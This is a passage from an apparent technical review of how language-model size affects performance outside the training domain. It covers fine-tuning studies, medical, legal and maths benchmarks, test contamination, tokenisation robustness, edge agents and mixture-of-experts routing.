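Other recent work also finds that fine-tuning narrows the in-domain gap between models of different sizes. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models of all sizes and families learned artificial languages almost perfectly. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that using a Qwen2.5 model six times larger helped little in relation extraction (identifying how the people and things in a text are connected) on general text. However, it compares only two broad sizes, and warns that the models in its wider comparisons differ in family as well as size.

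### The gap in small and large models

Subtracting one negative log-likelihood from another would not give a fair generalisation gap, because the experiments offer different numbers of options. Oh and Gobet also report a normalised score,

share captured = (ln k − negative log-likelihood) ÷ ln k

where k is the number of options. Guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. With two options, a negative log-likelihood of 0.37 gives (0.693 − 0.37) ÷ 0.693, or 0.47. The averages below cover 34 familiar and 15 unseen experiments where k is well defined, and the gaps follow from them.

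| Fine-tuned model | Familiar | Unseen | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6 billion | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 28% |
| Qwen3 1.7 billion | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 24% |
| Qwen3 4 billion | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 9% |
| Qwen3 8 billion | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Qwen3 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 6% |
| Llama 3 1 billion | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 42% |
| Llama 3 3 billion | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 28% |
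| Llama 3 8 billion | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 17% |

Here larger models scored higher outside the training domain, and their scores fell less between the familiar and unseen experiments. The unseen experiments do not seem to be inherently harder, since untuned models scored about the same on both sets. Qwen3 8B captured 0.32 of the available information on the familiar set and 0.34 on the unseen one, and Llama 3 8B captured 0.32 and 0.31.

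The benefit of adding parameters depends on the model's starting size. Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised the Llama score on unseen experiments from 0.34 to 0.40. Qwen3 improved sharply up to 4 billion parameters but scored 0.43 at both 4 and 8 billion. Oh and Gobet see no sign of a ceiling outside the training domain, which fits the Llama results better than the Qwen3 results.

The larger models were already better at the unseen experiments before fine-tuning, and they stayed better without gaining more from it. On these experiments, fine-tuning improved the Qwen3 models by 0.08 to 0.11 nats and the Llama models by 0.09 to 0.12, and in both families the largest model improved least. On the familiar set, fine-tuning helped the small models most (0.203 nats for Qwen3 0.6B and 0.138 for Qwen3 14B), so they caught up there. The small models' disadvantage on the unseen experiments seems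 to date from pretraining, as Huang and colleagues' account of interference between common and rare tasks would predict.

### Adapter rank in place of parameters

Oh and Gobet also varied the rank of the adapter from 4 to 64. They compared their models with Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that another group had fine-tuned on the same data with a rank of 8. The higher the rank, the smaller the model that could match Centaur on familiar experiments:

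| Adapter rank | Smallest size that matched Centaur |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion |
| 8 | 3 billion |
| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or more | 0.6 billion |

Qwen3 0.6B with a rank of 64 scored 0.513 (lower is better), slightly ahead of Qwen3 14B, which has 23 times the parameters and scored 0.516 with a rank of 4. This makes sense if the task needs only a modest amount of new skill, but more than a low-rank adapter can hold. Even a rank of 64 adds little overhead on a phone, since it increases the weights of a 2,048 × 2,048 layer by only about 6%.

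The match with Centaur is less exact than it looks. Centaur's 4-bit base weights and its rank of 8 may have limited its performance. When Oh and Gobet reran it with newer software, it scored on average 0.024 nats worse than its published results, a drop as large as the in-domain difference between the 1-billion and 8-billion Llama models.

The out-of-domain test used only rank 16, so the study doesn't show whether a higher rank can also make up for fewer parameters on unseen experiments. The rank-16 results give some reason for doubt. At that rank, Qwen3 1.7B matched Centaur on familiar experiments, but on unseen ones it captured 0.35 of the available information, compared with Centaur's 0.46. A higher rank might narrow that difference, or it might tie the small model more closely to its training data. The adapters already exist, so testing them on the unseen experiments would be a simple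 way to settle this.

Doubling the training data also helped less each time, with Qwen3 14B's gain on familiar experiments falling from 0.016 nats to 0.008. Every subset contained all 160 experiments, so each doubling added more people per experiment rather than new experiments. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider variety of experiments would help more with unseen ones, but they did not test this.

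### From psychology experiments to ordinary language tasks

Human choices are partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would fall well short of predicting them all. If the small models are already near that limit on familiar experiments, larger ones have little room to improve there, and only unseen experiments can show a difference. Questions with definite answers, such as those about medicines or deposits, may leave a larger model more room to improve in-domain, so its advantage there might not disappear.

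The advantage outside the domain also depended heavily on the kind of experiment. The table gives the share captured on the unseen ones:

| Type of experiment | Number | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3 1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off decisions | 2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Decisions in several steps | 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Repeated choices with uncertain rewards | 4 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
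| Miscellaneous | 7 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

About four-fifths of the gain from size comes from the miscellaneous group. Four of its seven experiments are about language, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or working out what a speaker is referring to. Only four of the 46 in-domain test experiments belong to this group. The other groups are much closer to the training data. For example, one kind of two-stage decision task appears in both collections, with different participants and details. Qwen3 14B beat Qwen3 0.6B by only 0.01 to 0.02 nats on the two unseen versions of that task.

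Size therefore mattered most in the new experiments that were least like the old ones and most like ordinary language use. This is encouraging for applying the result to a question-answering app, but it rests on seven experiments, and all eight models performed close to chance on the arithmetic one.

Fine-tuning also made some of the small models worse on experiments of this type. In the Stroop task, where a person must name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the colour the word spells, Qwen3 1.7B rose from 0.28 nats to 0.63 and Llama 3 3B from 0.29 to 0.45. Llama 3 8B and the Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters improved slightly.

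Oh and Gobet then ran the fine-tuned models on ordinary benchmarks, a more direct test of what a developer risks by fine-tuning. On GSM8K, which consists of school maths word problems, accuracy fell significantly in six of the eight models. Qwen3 0.6B lost 25 percentage points, and the larger Qwen3 models lost 15, 5, 17 and 12. Oh and Gobet suggest that larger models have room for both the old skill and the new one. The Llama models do not fit this explanation, since the 1-billion model lost 5 points, the 3-billion model none and the 8-billion model 10. However, a small model that solved few problems before fine-tuning has little to lose. On 14 planning tasks, the smallest Llama lost the most, an average of 15 points against 3 for the largest, while Qwen3 lost 4 to 7 at every size. Scores on tests of general language and common sense hardly changed at any size.

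### Medical text and mathematics

An experiment on ordinary language tasks points the same way, although it treated the small and large models differently. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on Italian medical tasks, such as filling in patient forms and answering exam questions. They compared these with Qwen3 32B, which they gave four worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

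Averaged over five tasks, the fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B scored 63.9 and the prompted 32-billion-parameter model scored 54.7. On six datasets held out of training, the larger model did better, scoring 61.7 against 39.3 for the small one.

The two averages cover different tasks, however. The unseen datasets contain only exam questions and entity recognition (finding mentions of diseases, symptoms and the like), and the large model had been much better at exam questions from the start. Restricting the in-domain average to those two tasks gives a fairer comparison:

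| Test | Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned | Qwen3 32B, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets, all five tasks | 63.9 | 54.7 |
| Training datasets, two tasks only | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| Unseen datasets, same two tasks | 39.3 | 61.7 |

On this basis the small model lost 24 points and the large one less than 5. The large model's prompts included examples from each new dataset, while the fine-tuned small model's had none, which accounts for some of the difference. But with four examples in its own prompts and no fine-tuning, the small model scored only 33.2 on the unseen datasets. Fine-tuning it on other medical data closed about a fifth of the gap to the large model.

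The comparison shows that a small specialist model can lose its lead over a large general one when the data change. It doesn't include a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show how much size alone would help if two models had the same training. The unseen datasets are also all medical, so none tests a shift as large as moving from pharmacy questions to questions about landlords.

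*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) applies the same training to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GSM8K problems and a method based on agreement between a model's answers in different languages. On mGPQA, a multilingual set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the average gains were 2.1%, 4.3% and 4.7%. As with Qwen3 on the psychology experiments, most of the benefit of size came at the lower end.

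The larger models here gained more from the same training, unlike in the psychology experiments. These gains are measured from each model's starting point, so they don't show whether the performance gap between the mathematics problems and the science questions narrowed.

### Examples from another dataset in the prompt

A developer who does not fine-tune can put worked examples in the prompt, but those may also come from the wrong domain. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested this with four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, but the labels in the prompt were "foo" and "bar", so they had to work out the rule from 32 examples instead of relying on the meaning of "positive".

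They took the examples either from SST-2, the collection of critics' sentences, or from a Rotten Tomatoes dataset. The table gives accuracy on the same SST-2 reviews in both cases:

| Model, smallest first | Examples from SST-2 | Examples from Rotten Tomatoes | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 80 | 44 | 36 |
| text-babbage-001 | 91 | 61 | 30 |
| text-curie-001 | 94 | 90 | 4 |
| text-davinci-001 | 93 | 92 | 1 |

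The test reviews stayed the same, so a harder test cannot explain the drop. The smallest model fell to the level of guessing. With only 100 test reviews, a loss of 4 points or less could be due to chance, but losses of 30 and 36 points are much too large for that.

OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models. The GPT-3 models with matching names seem to have 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. If the InstructGPT versions are similar, the collapse happened at the lower end of the compact range, and a model that would fit on some current phones was barely affected.

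The change of domain was also slight, since SST-2 takes its sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The small models' performance fell surprisingly far for such a small shift, which suggests that they had not learned the rule robustly. They might have lost much less with ordinary labels, because Wei and colleagues found in other experiments that small models rely mainly on the meaning of the labels.

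Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks written as instructions, can make up for some of the disadvantage of small size. It raised the accuracy of Google's 8-billion-parameter PaLM on tasks with meaningless labels by 9.6%, almost to the level of the 62-billion-parameter version without instruction tuning. Most current phone models have been instruction-tuned, so the 2023 results probably overstate their weakness.

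### Very small models

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on three sizes of GPT-2 (2019). They used 1,000 film reviews and kept 200 for testing. With five examples in the prompt, the models scored 48.5%, 49.5% and 53.5% from smallest to largest, close to chance. After fine-tuning, they scored 82.0%, 85.5% and 87.0%. Raja and Vats say they fine-tuned on the same five examples, but accuracy that high would be remarkable from so few.

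Their out-of-domain test changed the wording of the prompt, for example by asking for "good" or "bad" instead of "positive" or "negative". The fine-tuned models were accurate with every wording. The prompted models did worse with the new labels, especially the largest, but the smaller ones were barely better than chance and had little accuracy to lose. The reviews came from the same dataset throughout, so the experiment measures sensitivity to phrasing, not performance on new subjects.

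It may be more useful to train very small models on many tasks before the target task is known. Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU* with models below 500 million parameters. Training on a general mixture of tasks improved zero-shot performance by an average of 31% relative to the starting score, and adding tasks from the target's own domain brought a further 37.6%. If the two gains compound, a model that starts at 30% would reach about 39% and then 54%.

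Only the gain from the general mixture clearly measures generalisation to unfamiliar domains. The larger gain came from training on the target's own domain, so it measures adaptation. Instruction tuning added just 2%, unlike earlier results for large models. Albalak and colleagues report average gains, so their results don't show whether a 400-million-parameter model benefits more from a broad mixture than a 100-million-parameter one.

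## Comparisons of released models

A developer choosing a model for a phone app picks from those that companies have already released, and most published comparisons cover the same models. These comparisons are good evidence of how those models behave, but weaker evidence about the effect of size, because a larger model often also has newer training data, a longer context window and different post-training (further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning).

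In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) compare five small models, some trained for chat and some not. They gave each model 100 requests to write a command for a tool, such as a calculator or an email program, and each prompt spelled out everything the command should contain. Qwen2.5 0.5B got 72% right, while Phi-1.5, with 1.4 billion parameters, got none. Shahriar and Mastoi warn that the comparison shows how particular releases behave, "not a clean causal effect of parameter count".

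The gap between model sizes within one family also depended on how the models chose each token. Qwen2.5 1.5B beat the 0.5B version by 3 points when the models always chose the most probable next token, and by 47 points when they picked at random among the likely tokens, though the 47-point result comes from a single run.

### Newer models and larger models

Model age is probably the most serious complication. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of parameters an openly released model needs to reach a given score halves every three and a half months. If that rate held exactly, a model could match one released 20 months earlier with about a fiftieth of the parameters.

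Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies on 3,076 medical questions. The larger model scored 8.7 points higher on average. They describe the pairing as a way to isolate the effect of size, but in three of the six pairs the larger model is also newer. The table shows the larger model's lead on MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam.

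| Smaller model | Larger model | Months between releases | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 22.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 11.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | 0 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0.5 |

The larger model leads by an average of 11.5 points in pairs where it is newer and 6.1 points in pairs where both models came out in the same month. Six pairs are too few to measure the effect of age, and most of the difference comes from the Llama pair. Still, the benefit of size is probably smaller than the full 8.7 points.

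The choice of family can even reverse the apparent effect of size. On MedQA, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion total parameters, scored 88.8% and Ministral 8B scored 77.4%, but Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9%. Size therefore appears to help when Mistral Large 3 is compared with Ministral 8B and to hurt when it is compared with Qwen 3.5 9B. Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size as the Qwen model, scored 67.5%.

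The fairest comparison uses two sizes of model from the same family and generation, with the same prompts and settings. Even this is imperfect, because a company may train its small model on a different mixture of data or for longer. Comparisons across families are still useful for choosing a model for an app, but they don't isolate the effect of parameter count.

### Old benchmarks and fresh questions

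Models may also differ in how many leaked test questions they trained on. To measure this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the two sets in the number of steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old ones, so a model's lower score on GSM1k is unlikely to be due to harder problems.

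The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Scores fell at almost every size in the Phi and Mistral families, and Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. Scores for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models hardly fell.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose accuracy did not drop on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone. They suggest that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has been trained on the test. This is some evidence that smaller models lost more accuracy, but the loss did not follow a steady trend with size across model families. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times the parameters.

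Leaked test questions explained only part of the drop in accuracy. Models that assigned the GSM8K questions higher probability tended to lose more accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their training data, yet their accuracy hardly dropped.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Their significance test treated each model's score on the original problems as exact, although it came from only 100 questions.

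Later work found a much weaker effect. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only eight. The new versions of the problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

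The reasons for the remaining drops varied. Phi-2 stopped doing worse when it wrote a short program for each problem and the computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that it mostly set the problems up correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. Gemma 2 9B did worse only with the original prompt format, and larger numbers did not make it do worse, so Długosz and colleagues suspect that it had learned the pattern of the benchmark.

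Most of the 20 models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, including all eight affected ones, and none has more than 30 billion. The results are therefore weak evidence that small models are less robust than larger ones. All 20 models are also old by now.

Leaked questions could also raise the scores of large models, which can memorise more. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing each model only the answer choices and asking it to write the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest 9.3%. The larger model of a pair was 6.5 percentage points less likely to reconstruct the questions that only it answered correctly than questions in general. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain the larger models' lead, although hard questions may also be harder to reconstruct.

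### Changed names, numbers and tokens

Two studies from 2026 tested several sizes of the same model family on problems with altered surface details, which partly separates the effect of size from that of family. Neither study changed the domain, so they show little about how a pharmacy model would answer a landlord question.

Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, extended the template method to nine languages and 18 models. They made five versions of each of 248 problems and found no consistent link between a model's size and its loss, which grew with size in Gemma 3 and shrank with size in GPT-OSS. The table gives the results for their hardest versions, which have new names, new numbers and an added irrelevant sentence. The losses are calculated from their scores.

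| Model | Original score | Altered score | Loss in points | Relative loss | Loss in English | Loss in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.9 | 32.1 | 16.8 | 34% | 24.2 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.3 | 49.4 | 16.9 | 25% | 16.2 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6 | 54.6 | 17.0 | 24% | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67.0 | 52.3 | 14.7 | 22% | 16.8 | 21.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 70.4 | 8.7 | 11% | 5.8 | 16.6 |

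The GPT-OSS trend is clear, but the Gemma 3 trend differs from the description in the study's text. Gemma 3's average loss in points was practically the same at all three sizes, and its relative loss fell as size increased.

The average also combines two opposite patterns. The smallest Gemma 3 model lost the most in English but the least in Yoruba, where it solved only 7.7% of the original problems and so its score could not drop much further. The 4-billion-parameter model solved more than half of the original problems in five languages (English, Chinese, French, Japanese and Swahili), and in all five it lost more points than the two larger models. The 27-billion-parameter model lost the least in all of these languages except English.

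Comparing models across families would have given yet another answer. Llama 3 70B, an older model, lost 30.8 points in English, more than Gemma 3 4B. Qwen 3 32B lost 3.1 points and Gemma 3 27B lost 18.0, although they are close in size.

The other study changed only how the text reached the model. A tokeniser normally splits a given text in one fixed way, but other splits are possible, such as "time" into "ti" and "me". Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, chose splits at random and left the text itself unchanged. Such splits can occur in practice when a developer removes tokens from a model's vocabulary to make it more efficient. The table shows their results for three sizes of Qwen3, averaged over languages:

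| Model | Maths score, normal split | Relative loss | Question-answering score, normal split | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44.3 | 21.1% | 47.6 | 14.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9 | 19.9% | 58.1 | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 45.3 | 16.2% | 65.3 | 10.8% |

The maths result is unusually useful because the models' normal scores are almost equal. The 14-billion-parameter model lost less without starting from a higher score, so it was moderately more robust to the change. In question answering, models of every size lost about 7 points, and the relative loss was smaller for larger models only because they started higher.

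Model family again mattered more than size. On the maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B lost 27.5% and Gemma 3 12B lost 7.9%, a much wider gap than that between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. The results for Qwen3 4B on two multiple-choice tests are unusable because the model often failed to follow the instructions.

### Facts and language ability

Extra parameters may help some abilities more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models from seven families, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. One group of tests required models to recall facts from training, such as the answers to trivia questions. Another measured language ability, such as recognising a grammatical sentence or judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

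For each group, they fitted a line of the form

score = a + b × ln(N)

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants. Size explained about 81% of the variation in the factual scores and about 50% of the variation in the language scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, b was 0.059 for facts and 0.029 for language. Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters would therefore raise the expected factual score by 0.059 × ln(8 ÷ 3), or 0.058, and the expected language score by about half as much.

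This fits the theory of Huang and colleagues that a small model has no room for rarely useful features. An individual fact is rarely useful, whereas grammar matters in almost every sentence.

Parameter count only roughly predicts an individual model's factual score. OLMo-2 32B scored 0.58 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.43, a larger difference than the fitted line predicts for a tenfold increase in parameters. Qwen2.5 3B scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5 7B. The factual score also averages only two benchmarks, one of which tests common misconceptions.

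### Medicine, law and finance

If small models store fewer facts, they should do worst in subjects that depend on recalling facts. The medical results partly support this. The table shows the larger model's lead on each of Nananukul and Kejriwal's four tests. It lists the MedGemma pair separately because both models are from the same generation.

| Test | What it requires | Average lead, six pairs | Lead of MedGemma 27B over 4B |
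|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Judging a claim from a supplied abstract | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| MedQA | Diagnosis or treatment in a described case | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| MedMCQA | A single medical fact | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| MedBullets | Diagnosis or treatment in a described case | 13.4 | 13.2 |

The larger models had the smallest lead on PubMedQA, where the prompt supplied the evidence. PubMedQA may also leave little room for improvement, since the best model scored 81.6%, only slightly above GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023.

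MedBullets contains newer exam-style cases than MedQA and was harder for every model. Average scores were 12.3 points lower on MedBullets for the smaller models and 7.7 points lower for the larger ones. But the larger models' error rate grew by a larger factor, doubling from 7.6% to 15.3%, while the smaller models' rate rose by a factor of 1.75, from 16.4% to 28.7%. Both tests cover medicine, so these results don't measure how well the models generalise to a new subject.

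The usual multiple-choice format also understates the difference between sizes. On the three tests other than PubMedQA, the larger models led by 10.1 points when they were given answer choices and by 13.4 points when they had to write the answer. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the choices. Open questions are the better guide for the developer because people who ask a phone app about their medicines do not supply answer choices.

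Supplying text helps even extremely small models. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters that came within 2.9 points of a medically trained 7-billion model on PubMedQA, which supplies the text needed to answer. On MedQA it did little better than guessing. But it beat every model of up to 7 billion parameters in the comparison on MedMCQA, which tests recall, so the difference between recall and reading doesn't fully explain its results.

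A small model can do poorly even when the answer is in the text it is given. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested models on finding medical terms in clinical text. After fine-tuning, models with 27 billion parameters came close to those with 70 billion, but a 1.8-billion-parameter model did worse than the much older BERT. Medical specialisation gave no consistent advantage.

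Legal results are less clear. *SteuerLLM* (2026) compared models with 3 to 671 billion parameters on German tax-law exams. Larger models often did better within a family, but parameter count did not reliably predict scores across families. For example, Gemma 3 27B scored 23%, ahead of several larger models. Many of the smaller models' answers scored close to zero, so it is hard to tell how much those models differ.

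*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) tested nine models below 10 billion parameters on contracts, court holdings and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The largest, with 9 billion parameters, did worst overall. A mixture-of-experts model that used 3 billion parameters per token matched GPT-4o mini on average. The nine models come from different families, so the result is better evidence about those models than about the effect of adding parameters.

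*JFinBench* (2026) found a fairly strong correlation (0.82) between size and score on Japanese financial certification exams across nine open models. Lack of knowledge was the most common cause of error for most models. But post-training raised Kimi K3.1 Pro 3.5 points above Kimi K3, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models about twice its size. The models the paper names are far too large for a phone, so the correlation may not hold between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

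The evidence suggests that small models are at the greatest disadvantage when they must recall specialised facts without help, at least in medicine. The evidence for ranking whole subjects by the size of this disadvantage is much weaker, because the studies used different models and exams, and a subject such as law involves both recall and reading.

### Agents on edge-style hardware

An agent calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. In *Agentic Performance at the Edge*, Wang and Woisetschläger (2026) tested Qwen, Phi and Mistral models as agents on computer operations tasks. In 25 financial tasks the models had to find the cause of unexpected cloud costs, and in 35 reliability tasks they had to trace faults in computer systems. Every model had the same tools, prompts and limit of 12 steps, and ran with three random seeds. The models ran on a powerful workstation graphics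 processor as a stand-in for edge hardware.

Scores did not rise steadily with size in any of the three families. The versions of Qwen trained for programming scored highest, and those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all averaged 33.9%, though the smallest of the three was the fastest. Phi-4 Mini scored 28.6%, while the older Phi-3.5, which also has 3.8 billion parameters, scored close to zero.

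The kind of task affected scores more than most changes in model size did. The best financial scores were roughly 56% to 63%, while the best reliability scores were only 6% to 10%. There were 35 reliability tasks, each worth almost 3 percentage points, so at these low scores a difference between two sizes may reflect only one or two tasks. The gap between the two kinds of task is not strictly a generalisation gap, because the researchers did not train the models on either kind. The reliability tasks are also harder because they require combining evidence from several sources.

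Models from different families also failed in different ways. About 90% of the failures in Qwen models were wrong answers at the end of a completed run. In Phi models, 65% of the failures on reliability tasks involved both a tool error and running out of steps. A larger Phi model might therefore improve by using tools more reliably, without being any better at diagnosing faults.

An overall score can hide all of this. The Qwen models averaged 49.7% accuracy on financial tasks and 5.9% on reliability tasks, which gives about 24% on the benchmark's 25 financial and 35 reliability tasks. Swapping those counts would raise the score to about 31%, a larger difference than the gains from size in some of the comparisons above.

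## Mixtures of experts and other specialised pathways

Many of the models compared so far are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, so adding parameters need not slow it down much. Setting aside some parameters for medicine and others for law also seems a natural way to handle unfamiliar text. Whether this works depends on how the model selects parameters and how it handles text that none of them were trained for.

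### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A Transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with several parallel ones, the experts, and a small router. For each token, the layer does the following:

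1. The router multiplies the token's current vector x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score per expert.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights p that add up to 1. An expert's weight is e raised to its score, divided by the total of these terms for all experts.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights and skips the rest.
4. Each chosen expert E processes x, and the layer adds up the results, multiplying each by its expert's weight.

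output = sum of pᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the chosen experts

For example, if four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the output is 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x). The chosen experts may differ from token to token and from layer to layer. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Experts are often smaller than the network they replace. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller experts to match mixtures to dense models. A layer with 32 experts, each a quarter of the normal size, uses as many feed-forward parameters per token as a dense layer when four are active, but it stores eight times as many.

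Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = n × sum of (fᵢ × Pᵢ) over all n experts

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is its average weight. With four equally used experts, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert receives everything with a weight of 1, the penalty is 4.

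Ordinary training does not produce experts that specialise in subjects such as medicine or law. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in a standard mixture, and the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A question about a landlord and a question about a medicine both contain these kinds of words, so they use many of the same experts. A domain is left without an expert mainly when designers tie experts to domains.

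### A domain without an expert

In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave each domain its own expert. They trained on eight domains: news sentences, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. The model has no learned router. During training, each token goes to the expert for its document's source.

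They then tested the model on eight other sources, including commercial contracts, COVID-19 papers, computer code, old books and tweets. None had an expert of its own, so the researchers treated the domain as something to estimate from the text:

weight of expert j ∝ (probability of the text so far under expert j) × (prior weight of expert j)

Suppose the text so far is a letter about a deposit. Compared with its probability under the review expert, the letter is six times as probable under the court-opinion expert and three times as probable under the web expert. With equal prior weights, the court-opinion, review and web experts get weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If their probabilities for "landlord" as the next word are 5%, 1% and 2%, the mixture's probability is 0.6 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% = 3.7%.

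The table shows average perplexity on the eight unseen domains, where lower is better. "Active" means the parameters of the model with a single expert switched on.

| | 125 million active | 350 million | 760 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters of the mixture | 512 million | 1.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Dense model | 25.9 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Dense model, equal data from each domain | 25.3 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
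| Best single expert | 28.8 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| All experts, equal weights | 27.2 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| All experts, weights estimated while reading | 21.9 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| All experts, prior weights from a sample of the domain | 21.4 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

At every size, sending unfamiliar text to one expert was worse than using a dense model, even though the researchers picked the best expert for each test after seeing the results. Estimated weights worked much better. The method in the last row is a mild form of adaptation because it uses about 100,000 tokens from the target domain, but the method in the row above is almost as good without them.

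The model did not always favour the expert whose label seemed the closest match. For commercial contracts, it gave most of the weight to the expert trained on web pages rather than the one trained on court opinions.

The advantage over dense models shrank as the models grew. The mixture whose weights were estimated as it processed the text had 13% lower perplexity than the dense model trained on balanced data at 125 million active parameters, but the same perplexity at 1.3 billion. Much of the average gain came from tweets, where the improvement was by far the largest.

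The mixtures also compare less well by total parameters, which determine whether a model fits on a phone. The 512-million-parameter mixture scored no better than a dense model of 350 million, and the 1.8-billion mixture did worse than a dense model of 1.3 billion. This comparison slightly favours the dense models, which in both cases had twice as many processors for the same 48 hours of training. But the mixture also loses its speed advantage, because estimating how much weight to give each expert means running the text through all of them.

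In these results, larger models predicted unfamiliar text better, but the percentage gap in perplexity between unseen and familiar domains did not shrink. The dense models' perplexity on familiar domains fell from 20.6 at the smallest size to 13.8 at the largest. On unseen domains, it was 26% higher than on familiar ones for the smallest model and 29% higher for the largest. For the mixture with sampled prior weights, the gap grew from 20% to 27%. Some of the gap at each size comes from the texts themselves, but those texts were the same for every model.

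Gururangan and colleagues also switched off one expert at a time in the smallest mixture and tested the model on that expert's domain. Average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of models trained from scratch without the domain. This suggests that most of what the model learned about a domain was in that domain's expert.

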